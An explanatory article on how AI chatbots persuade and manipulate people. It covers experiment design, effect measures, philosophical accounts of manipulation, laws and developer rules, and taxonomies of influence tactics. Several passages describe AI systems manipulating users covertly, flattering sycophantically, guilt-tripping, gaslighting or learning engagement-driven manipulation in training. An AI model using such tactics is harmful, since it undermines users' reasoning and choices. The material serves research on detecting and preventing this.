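# How AI systems persuade and manipulate people: trust, leverage, emotion and other channels of influence

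## What counts as influence, and how a change of mind is measured

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change what people believe, want or do. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Campaigns and companies set up some chatbots to persuade. Others influence decisions without being set up to do so, as when an answer to a factual question determines how somebody votes. Researchers want to know through which channels this happens, how large the effects are, and which channels a person would have good reason to resent. The main candidates are argument, deception, trust, emotion, and control over what a person stands to gain or lose.

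### Three forms of influence

In this literature, influence is a neutral term for any process by which one party changes what another believes, wants or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) follows older work in philosophy and bioethics in dividing influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion.

Coercion uses a threat or an incentive so strong that the person has no acceptable alternative. For example, the victim of a mugger with a knife hands over his wallet without changing his mind about who ought to have it.

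Exploitation means taking unjust advantage of somebody's circumstances. A tow-truck driver who finds a family stranded at midnight and charges ten times the usual price exploits them, even though the tow leaves them better off. Philosophers disagree about whether the injustice belongs in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* entry starts from the idea of taking unfair advantage. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argued instead that exploiting a person means using her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which is typically wrong but not wrong by definition. On Wood's account, showing that a companion app exploits loneliness leaves open whether it is wrong to do so, whereas on the other account it already involves showing that the app treats its users unfairly.

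Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in principle, resist. This definition is deliberately broad, covering both a friend who talks you into seeing a film and a salesman who flatters you into buying a coat. Some writers extend the word to force and threats, while others reserve it for reasons and evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues take a middle position, treating rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion, though how to tell them apart is disputed. Persuasion can also overlap with exploitation. In their example of exploitation, an AI system uses a person's weak grasp of a language to manipulate them, which is also persuasion.

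*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) starts from a textbook definition in which a persuasive message is one intended to shape, reinforce or change another person's responses. Whether a computer program intends anything is an open question, which El-Sayed and colleagues avoid by calling an AI output persuasive if it reaches users in a manner likely to convince them. Under the textbook definition, strengthening a view someone already holds also counts as persuasion.

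### Why a conversation differs from an advertisement

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing. A chatbot is a language model used to continue a dialogue. After the initial training, developers train the model on human feedback: people rate or compare its replies, and developers adjust it to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them.

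Most researchers create an AI persuader by taking a commercial model and writing into its system prompt which view to argue for. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, for instance, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed models to get participants to sign a petition without revealing this aim.

A television advertisement delivers the same message to every viewer. The internet let advertisers target messages more precisely, but, as Rogiers and colleagues point out, people still had to write them. A language model writes a new message for each person at each turn of the conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why this creates a different kind of risk. The system can adjust to what the user has just written, so it can answer a specific objection, such as one about cost. The exchange can continue for weeks, and the user's view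 can shift in steps too small to notice. And no human reviews most conversations between users and chatbots, whereas anybody can watch an advertisement and complain about it.

### The standard experiment

Researchers use a fairly uniform design to test whether a conversation changes someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants read a statement about British policy and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to talk with a persuader or to have a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral and non-political. The conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the same basic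 design with almost 77,000 people, but measured each opinion with three questions instead of one.

The control group is needed because people's ratings change even when nobody argues with them. People think again, or read the question differently the second time. Random assignment makes this drift equal in the two groups, on average, so subtracting the control group's change removes it. Subtraction works less well when people change their answers to be polite, because a control group that chatted about a neutral subject can't guess which answer would please the researchers, as people who just heard one side argued for ten minutes can.

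Suppose the treated group's average goes from 50 to 58 and the control group's from 50 to 51. The effect is the rise of 8 less the drift of 1, or 7 percentage points. This percentage-point shift is the most common figure in the literature on attitudes. (In practice researchers usually compare the two groups' second ratings and use the first ratings to make the estimate more precise, which comes to much the same thing.)

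An average of 58 can describe very different groups of people. Suppose 100 treated participants all started at 50. They might all end at 58. Or 80 might end at 51, the same as the controls, while 20 end at 86. Or half might end at 71 while the other half, irritated by the sales talk, drop to 45. A campaign manager would want to know which of these happened, because the first is a faint preference in everyone, the second is 20 new enthusiasts, and the third includes a backlash that can't be seen in the average.

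Some studies therefore also count people. Hackenburg and colleagues report both the average and the share of initial opponents who ended up in support, which was 48% among those who talked to an AI system. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) rely on counts throughout. Their Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They record a "flip" when a person's rating crosses the midpoint to the side the model argued for. They record a "strengthened" belief when someone who was neutral or already on that side moves at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Any such cut-off is crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a much larger move from 10 to 45 is not counted.

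### Odds ratios

When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a person signed, researchers often report an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of 100 people act in the treated group and 30 of 100 in the control group. The odds of acting are the number who act divided by the number who do not, which gives 40/60, or 0.67, for the treated group and 30/70, or 0.43, for the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.56. The treated group had a third more people who acted, not 56% more. The difference is also 10 percentage points. Here the points are shares of people, but the literature uses the same unit for positions on an agreement scale.

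For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities. If 4 in 100 people change their minds in one group and 3 in 100 in the other, the odds ratio is 1.35, while the true increase is a third. For common outcomes, the two measures differ widely. Readers can check this with the raw counts that Akbulut and colleagues publish. In the rows below, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the comparison group read a set of cards arguing for the same side.

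| Outcome | Read cards | Talked to the model | Ratio of shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to sign a petition for the side argued | 409 of 1,218 (34%) | 462 of 1,192 (39%) | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Flipped investment preference | 153 of 435 (35%) | 314 of 504 (62%) | 1.77 | 3.05 |
| Flipped supplement preference | 234 of 505 (46%) | 197 of 484 (41%) | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The share of people who changed their preferred fund rose from 35% to 62%, which is a large increase but less than a doubling. The odds ratio for the same change is 3.05, which readers could mistake for a tripling of the share.

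Estimates of this kind come with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The petition result in the table has an interval from 1.06 to 1.48, which is evidence of an effect because it excludes 1. In the same experiment, the odds ratio for donating money was also 1.25, but fewer people donated, and the interval runs from 0.98 to 1.58. That interval includes 1, so the donation result is compatible with no effect.

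### What the control group does

In the last row of the table, 41% of the people who talked to the model crossed the midpoint. An even larger share of the control group did so after reading the cards. The odds ratio is below 1 because of that comparison, so it doesn't mean the model failed to persuade people.

Researchers choose among three main kinds of control group. A group that receives no message gives the largest and least specific effect, because the figure includes everything the treated group experienced, even ten minutes of attention to a subject they rarely think about. Giving the control group a neutral chat removes the effect of talking to a chatbot and leaves the effect of the persuasive content and its delivery. Giving it static text that argues for the same side leaves only what the model adds to a written case, through dialogue and any points of its own.

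The measured effect of a conversation depends on what it is compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that talking with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, shifted opinion by 10.5 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and by 3.6 points compared with a group that read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Both figures describe the same conversations. The 3.6-point advantage can also be accurately reported as conversation being 52% more persuasive than the message, since 3.6 is about half of the roughly 7 points that the message achieved by itself.

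Static controls also differ from one another. Akbulut and colleagues presented their cards as summaries of search results in the policy experiments, analysts' views in the investment experiments, and focus group reviews in the health experiments. The cards alone flipped 31% of eligible people on policy, 35% on investments and 46% on supplements. The researchers acknowledge that this stronger baseline may partly explain why the model looked weak on health. They also suspect that the model was less engaging on that topic, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. Every group saw either the cards or the model, so the study cannot show how much of the change would have happened without them.

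Time is another thing to hold equal. Rogiers and colleagues describe an early study of a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, in which static text could work as well as the interactive version if people spent longer with it. If a study compares ten minutes of dialogue with one minute of reading, a result in favour of dialogue may be partly due to the extra nine minutes.

### Belief, intention and action

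The 0 to 100 rating records a stated belief. A stated intention goes a step further, because the participant says she would do something, such as sign a petition or consult an adviser. An action means she actually does it, which requires her to give up something, such as time or money. Studies also use weaker outcomes, such as asking readers how persuasive they found a message, but readers may find a message persuasive without changing their minds.

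The petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues measure intention and action separately. After the conversation, participants said whether they wished to sign a real petition from a British campaigning organisation. Those who did could go on to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. They could give up at any point, and only a completed signature counted. Akbulut and colleagues instead asked people whether they would sign anonymously for a non-profit that the researchers had invented, and treated the answer as a commitment in principle. They always offered the petition that matched the participant's final opinion, so people could count as signing for the model's side only if they ended up on that side. A change of belief therefore directly affects the measure of commitment. For a costlier test, they asked participants to give up part of a bonus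 of about three dollars or pounds, which the participants believed to be at stake.

Attitudes are easier to measure than actions, but they may be a poor substitute. Hackenburg and colleagues compared attitude change with petition signing across 15 combinations of model and prompt in one experiment and eight persuasion strategies in another. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few data points, these tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the two effects also appeared mainly in different people. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had.

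This can happen because someone whose agreement climbs from 20 to 45 adds 25 points to the average but still has no reason to sign, while someone who agreed all along may only need to be asked. An experiment that measures only agreement would miss the effect on the second person, even though she is the one who signs. The scale could in theory explain part of the pattern, since a person at 95 has little room to rise, but the researchers checked this and concluded that it did not account for the difference. Signing a petition or making a small donation is easy, though, and the researchers leave open whether a conversation would do as much for a decision about vaccination or diet.

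## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A shift of ten points on an agreement scale looks the same whether a chatbot produced it with good evidence or by making people feel ashamed. Most people would accept the evidence but resent the shaming. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence to weigh. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the person's reasoning. This description is rough, and philosophers disagree about how to make it exact.

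*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the usual scheme in bioethics, which divides influence into rational persuasion, coercion by irresistible threats, and manipulation, which covers everything in between. This definition of manipulation is too broad. A man who wears a suit to a job interview is trying to make an impression by something other than argument, since one outfit reveals little about how he usually dresses, but few people would say that he is manipulating the interviewer.

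The suit is one of many examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026. In another, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or get her to doubt her own judgement. A good test should count most of these tactics as manipulation, but not the suit.

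### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

Susser and colleagues argue that people can allow for influences they notice. A shopper who knows that slow music is meant to keep her in the shop can take that into account. If she doesn't know, she acts for reasons she can't recognise. Persuasion and coercion are both open by comparison. A mugging victim, for example, knows why he is handing over his wallet. By the same test, a nutrition label encourages healthier eating openly and helps customers think, while a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level relies on a habit that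 customers don't notice. Susser and colleagues consider the salad placement plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

A good deal of manipulation happens in plain view. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip. Nothing about this is hidden, yet it looks like manipulation.

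Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the covert kind. That describes a salesman whose flattery the customer sees through, but not Mike, who hides nothing and still gets his way.

Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Mike. If influence has to stay hidden to count as manipulation, then whether a salesman manipulates depends on whether the customer notices. Two salesmen could each tell a customer that the car will impress her colleagues, and only one would be a manipulator, because the other's customer had read an article about sales tricks. A sufficiently alert public could not be manipulated at all, which shifts responsibility from the manipulator to the victim. Defenders of the test could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, which would deal with the salesmen but not with Mike.

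### Getting round reason

Blumenthal-Barby's own account, as El-Sayed and colleagues summarise it, covers Mike's case. She distinguishes two kinds of influence. The first bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness and rational evaluation. The second, which includes Mike's, counters reason by triggering a conscious emotion or desire that conflicts with the person's considered judgement. Janice may have concluded that New York is safe enough, but the guilt stops her acting on that conclusion without changing it.

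What counts as bypassing reason is hard to define. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, but hardly anything else bypasses reason so completely, and none of Irving's tactics do. A looser definition, which counts every appeal to something other than reasons, includes too much. A photograph of a diseased lung gives no new information to a smoker who already knows the risks, but it may help her take them seriously after years of ignoring them. Asking a child how he would feel if someone took his toy also appeals to feeling, and few parents would call it manipulation.

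El-Sayed and colleagues accept that suitable emotions are part of good reasoning. But then someone has to judge which emotions are suitable, and defining manipulation as bypassing reason doesn't help with that.

### Faulty beliefs, attention and feelings

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The photograph of the lung isn't manipulative by this test, because fear of cancer is a suitable emotion for a smoker. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't warrant. The test is relatively easy to apply to a written conversation, since a reader can check the claims and judge whether the danger justifies the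 alarm.

The standards could be the influencer's own or the objectively correct ones. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centred because it uses the influencer's standards. Mike sincerely believes that Janice ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he isn't leading her astray. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, so Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is in fact excessive. The objective version suits chatbots better because it is unclear whether a chatbot has any view of its own about how guilty someone ought to feel.

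Nagging is a problem for both versions. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times in a week may not be misleading anyone, and the parent who gives in may have true beliefs and reasonable feelings but be tired. In 2025 Noggle therefore widened the account to cover mistakes in general. He now argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake even if every belief behind it is sound. But pressure may not always work this way, since a parent could sensibly decide that ending the nagging is worth buying the phone.

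### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account, someone acts manipulatively if he uses a method to get another person to do, think or feel something and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons for doing so. One test is whether he would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. For example, a salesman may sincerely believe that a car suits a customer, but flatter her because flattery sells cars. He acts manipulatively because he disregards whether the flattery shows her why the car suits her, which it doesn't.

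Klenk originally called this careless influence, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that readers took "careless" to mean lazy. A skilled trickster plans with great care, so Klenk now calls it the indifference view. His example there is fake news, which people often share to show which group they belong to. They don't have to want anyone to believe the story, so they aren't exactly deceiving, but they don't choose it for the reasons it reveals either.

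The account handles Mike and the salesmen, but it also counts a lot of ordinary behavior as manipulation. It implies that a father who gets his toddler into her coat by turning it into a race is manipulating her, and so are most people who sell things. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is bad by definition. The drawback is that showing that a chatbot manipulates its users wouldn't settle whether it does anything wrong.

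### Harm to the target

Barnhill keeps Noggle's idea that a manipulator makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, but she adds a condition. The person must fall short in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. Under this definition, a friend who calms a nervous speaker by overstating how well the rehearsal went would not be manipulating the speaker.

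It also excuses too much. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative trick to stop her. She is better off, and he may have been right to do it, but an honest way would have been better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it that other considerations can outweigh. If Irving's trick needs justifying even though it helped her, then it was still manipulation despite the benefit.

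### Four hard cases

The table applies each test to four cases. The verdicts follow from the definitions, since the philosophers discuss only some of these cases directly.

| Test | Open guilt trip | True but one-sided briefing | Beneficial default | Fitness coach's shaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Only if the audience takes it for balanced | Often | No |
| Bypassing or countering reason | Yes, if guilt defeats judgement | Not obviously | Yes, if it works by inertia | Yes, if shame defeats judgement |
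| Faulty state of mind | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes, if it leaves a false picture | Not obviously | Yes, if the shame is excessive |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Depends why the adviser chose the facts | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Yes, if chosen only because it works |
| Harm to the target's interests | Depends on what she gives up | Depends on the decision | No | Depends on the result |

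Disclosing an attempt to influence someone doesn't necessarily weaken it. Klenk describes an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Similarly, a chatbot that disclosed it was trying to persuade you would pass a test that counts only hidden influence as manipulation, but the disclosure wouldn't make its appeals to guilt any gentler.

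A civil servant gives a minister five true arguments for a new railway but leaves out that the latest passenger forecast is half the original one. The briefing doesn't bypass the minister's reason, since she reasons properly from what she has, but it leaves her with a false picture of the likely demand. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which somebody who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

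Whether the civil servant is manipulating the minister depends largely on what she thinks his role is. If she knows he is there to argue for the railway, she can discount his case and ask to hear the other side. If she thinks he is giving neutral advice, she has no reason to do either. The same five facts can therefore be rational persuasion if he is openly an advocate, but manipulation if she believes he is neutral. People are in the same position as the misled minister when they think a chatbot is neutral but its operator has told it to argue for one side.

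An employer enrols staff in a pension scheme by default, and many stay in because they never get round to opting out. They are better off for it. Defenders of such schemes argue that some default is unavoidable. Noggle replies that bumping into people on a crowded underground train is also unavoidable, but a passenger still may not deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door so that he misses his interview. The better defence of the pension scheme is that it benefits staff, and an employer who explains the default in a clear letter also isn't hiding it.

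El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who presents scientific evidence for exercise and also shames the client about her body. These are different means of influence, so a researcher reading the transcript has to judge each separately rather than classify the coach as a whole as a rational persuader or a manipulator. The two may still not be fully separable, because a client who feels humiliated may accept a weak study that she would otherwise have questioned.

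No test matches ordinary judgment in every case, and some philosophers conclude that no definition exists. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that "manipulation" covers a family of cases that resemble clear examples to different degrees, with no sharp boundary. More practically, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, such as shaming, and asking whether that feature is a problem. Researchers take roughly this approach when they study AI systems, where the question of intent makes a single definition even harder to find.

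### What changes when the influencer is a machine

Susser and colleagues say that manipulators act intentionally, and Klenk says that they aim at something. It isn't obvious that a computer program does either. Software that tries out different layouts and notifications and keeps whichever make people stay longest could end up with designs that anybody would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that the software manipulates, say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or blame its designers for carelessness.

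Carroll and colleagues describe four respects in which an AI system's behaviour can be more or less like manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't choose a definition of manipulation.

Training adjusts an AI system to increase a score, called the reward, or to reduce an error measure, called the loss. If influencing people improves that number, the system has an incentive to influence them, even if nobody wants it to.

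Suppose a social media feed can show a user either a calm post or an angry one. The calm post doesn't change her mood, and she reads for five minutes today and five tomorrow. The angry post keeps her reading for only four minutes today, but it leaves her agitated and she reads for eight minutes tomorrow. A system trained to maximise today's reading will show the calm post, while one trained to maximise the two-day total will show the angry post, because twelve minutes is more than ten. The second system's designers asked only for more reading over a longer period, but it achieves this by changing the user's mood.

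Carroll and colleagues find such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, with boxes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, and arrows showing what affects what. The system has an incentive to control the user's mood if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through her mood, to its reward. In the example, arrows run from today's post to her mood tomorrow, and from her mood to tomorrow's reading. Designers can try to break the path by penalising influence, or by training the system as if its choices had no effect on her mood. In practice, it is often unclear which boxes to draw, and a person's beliefs can't be cleanly separated from her preferences.

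A chatbot can acquire manipulative habits in two ways. First, a language model learns to reproduce the manipulation in novels and on the internet because doing so helps it predict text. Later, if the people who rate its replies prefer a confident tone even when an answer is wrong, training will make the model sound more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

An incentive to influence people only shows that a system would be rewarded for doing so. The system may never learn to exploit that incentive during training, and a system can also influence people by accident.

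**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this does not imply the system is conscious, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. Henry Ashton proposes a definition based on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result happens, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight and benefit are hard to establish for a language model because it has no readily accessible list of what it expects and values.

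Another approach is to infer intent from behaviour. Kenton and colleagues, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a sales chatbot flatters its customers. Researchers could test it on simulated customers who dislike flattery. If it switches to another tactic that sells, the flattery looks like a means to a sale. If it keeps flattering them, the flattery looks more like a habit left over from training. Such a test can show that a system pursues influence systematically, though nobody has agreed how much adaptation would amount to intent.

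**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. Janice is again a counterexample. She knows what Mike is doing and doesn't welcome it, but he hasn't coerced her, because she could still go to New York.

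Covertness is also hard to measure. Users may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it tried to change their minds can prompt them to say yes.

**Harm.** To judge whether a system harmed someone, we need to know how she would have fared without it. Comparing her with how she was at the start isn't enough, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead try to estimate how she would have changed without the system, but they have to decide what "without the system" means. For a news feed, it could mean posts in order of time, a competitor's feed, or no feed. If a feed changes someone's political views, whether the change harmed her is itself a political question. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement, but it would also include software that arranges mathematics exercises to help pupils learn more.

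### Two definitions for AI outputs

El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their two definitions so that researchers can apply them to what a model writes. Both definitions start with the same clause, which covers any output likely to get users to form, strengthen or alter a belief, preference or behavior.

An output is rationally persuasive if it persuades by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Because the evidence must be both relevant and trustworthy, a true statement about a side issue fits neither the wording nor the purpose of this definition.

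A persuasive output is manipulative if it meets two further conditions:

- It exploits cognitive biases and heuristics, or misrepresents information. Heuristics are mental shortcuts, such as trusting what looks familiar, and cognitive biases are the predictable errors they can lead to.
- It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

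Both conditions are necessary. A writer who puts the most important warning first is using the fact that readers pay most attention to the beginning, but she improves their decision, so her text meets only the first condition. The pension default is harder to classify, because it relies on inertia and leaves many staff with an option they never really chose.

Although El-Sayed and colleagues quote Susser's account with approval, their definition of manipulation doesn't require the influence to be hidden, so it can cover Mike's guilt trip. It doesn't require a bad result either. The one-sided briefing is harder to classify. Its five true arguments for a railway are relevant facts, so it looks like rational persuasion, but omitting the forecast arguably misrepresents the project, so it also looks like manipulation. Two careful readers could label the same text differently, and some texts will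 meet the definitions of both rational persuasion and manipulation, or of neither. For example, somebody who repeats a request until the other person gives up may meet neither, because they provide no evidence and need not exploit a bias or misrepresent anything.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Either can occur without the other. Rational persuasion can lead to a bad outcome, as when someone is given good evidence for feeding a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. When Irving tricks Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner, the outcome is good, but the trick still bypasses her reasoning. An AI system that manipulates someone into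 believing she has no friends, and so leads her to hurt herself, causes both kinds of harm.

The usual explanation of process harm is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Susser and colleagues argue that it can lead people to act towards ends they haven't chosen, or for reasons that aren't authentically their own. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Her objection is stronger against the view that manipulation destroys autonomy than against the view that manipulation damages it. Othello, for example, chooses to kill Desdemona, but Iago has made sure he bases that choice on false information.

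The experiments in the previous section can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation by measuring opinion change alone. A ten-point shift is evidence that a conversation changed opinions, but it doesn't show whether the conversation bypassed people's reasoning or whether the new opinion will harm them. Checking how the conversation affected their reasoning requires reading the transcripts, and checking for harm requires following what people do afterwards.

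### Where laws and developers draw the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI outright. Its ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote already contained these elements. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

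In the terms used above, the law requires both process harm and outcome harm. A chatbot that makes somebody feel guilty enough to buy a scarf she didn't want has impaired her decision, but a wasted twenty euros would hardly count as significant harm. The harm could be significant if the same tactic led her to stop taking her medicine. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a regulator need not always prove that anyone meant to distort behaviour. However, the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about tactics that a system learned in training.

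Anthropic's own rules for its Claude models do not require proof of harm. The constitution it published in January 2026 forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. Claude could tell a smoker that she would save a thousand pounds a year by stopping, if the figure is right, but not that her children will stop loving her, unless there is some reason to think so. This is close to Noggle's standard that an emotion should suit the situation. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign, which makes concealment evidence of manipulation but not part of its definition.

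OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. That would cover the civil servant's briefing if a model wrote it to advance its own agenda. A user who asks for the best case for the railway is in a different position because she knowingly chose a one-sided argument. OpenAI's rule depends on whose purpose the model serves, and Anthropic's rule about emotion on whether the appeal fits the facts. Both rules allow a frightening but accurate warning that a lump needs a doctor's attention.

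## How researchers sort the ways an AI system can influence people

A chatbot could manipulate somebody by posing as her friend, by frightening her, or by making it tedious to refuse, and a company would need a different remedy for each. Researchers have therefore listed the ways to influence people, but their lists are hard to compare because they classify different things. El-Sayed and colleagues classify psychological mechanisms and the model features that contribute to them. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, classify the tactics people use to talk each other into something. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) classifies a chatbot's manner of speaking by its attitude, authority and reasoning.

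### Six mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues compiled their map from published research and from workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics and economics. They call it a starting point rather than a complete list. They also judge how much process harm (harm to a person's reasoning) each mechanism involves.

They put deception and lack of transparency at the top. A model can make false statements sound believable, produce realistic voices or images without marking them as synthetic, pretend to be human, or claim expertise it doesn't have. In their view, this always bypasses a person's rational decision-making.

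Manipulative strategies are also high in process harm. They include pressure to conform, appeals to guilt, exaggerated dangers, gaslighting (making someone doubt their grasp of reality), turning "us" against "them", scapegoating, threats and empty promises. For example, a chatbot might threaten to end the conversation unless the user does as it asks.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. A chatbot encourages it by saying "I", having a human name or simulating feelings, and a robot or on-screen character can add a face, a gaze and gestures. The harm is intermediate and depends on how far the system creates a false impression of being human. For example, a cartoon guide with a friendly face can still give accurate reasons to take the train.

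An AI system can build trust and rapport by being polite, praising users, mirroring their emotions, claiming shared interests, and talking as if it had a relationship with them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of what is correct, also builds trust and rapport. El-Sayed and colleagues rate the risk as intermediate because trust makes people more open to both good arguments and tricks. But they hold that a system that acts like a friend always risks deceiving the user, because AI systems have no feelings or bonds.

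Altering the choice environment means arranging options or information so that one choice is more likely. A model can suggest a figure that anchors later estimates, set a default, describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss, or cherry-pick facts. It can also add a decoy, a third option that makes one of the other two look better. Some arrangement is unavoidable because any answer has to put something first. The arrangement becomes manipulative if, for example, it distracts people from the most relevant information.

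The last mechanism is personalisation, in which a model can remember what a user told it and adapt to their preferences, opinions, personality or mood. If a model tells a hurried traveller that the train is fast and an environmentally minded one that it pollutes less, each gets a good reason and remains free to weigh it. The danger of personalisation is that it strengthens other mechanisms, as when a model aims frightening messages at someone prone to anxiety.

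The ranking is a judgement about which mechanisms are likely to do harm, meant to help decide which safeguards to develop first. El-Sayed and colleagues say it is not an exact science. The ranking doesn't account for how often chatbots use each mechanism. The map also omits plain argument, because it covers only mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion.

### Seven strategies of conversation

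Muir and colleagues started from conversations between people. They screened 2,129 publications and drew on 34 that described influence in settings such as negotiations, families, medical consultations and online grooming. They kept the techniques that turned up in several settings, 42 in all, and grouped them under seven strategies:

- Rapport and liking, such as being friendly, paying compliments or pointing out similarities.
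- Negotiating, such as exchanging favours, promising rewards or reminding someone of a commitment.
- Appeals to emotion, such as humour, stories, empathy, anger or guilt.
- Appeals to logic, such as reasons, evidence or counterarguments.
- Appeals to authority, whether a superior's or the speaker's own credentials.
- Social proof, such as citing social norms or applying peer pressure.
- Pressure, such as threats, intimidation, persistence or blaming the victim.

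To find out how people see these techniques when they are the target, the researchers asked 164 people in the UK to imagine somebody pressing them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money or stealing from their employer. Participants rated 40 of the 42 techniques. The other two were left out because some people in a pilot study hadn't understood them. One scale ran from 1 for persuasion, through 4 for manipulation, to 7 for coercion. Others measured harm, likely success, freedom to refuse, and how well hidden the speaker's intentions would be.

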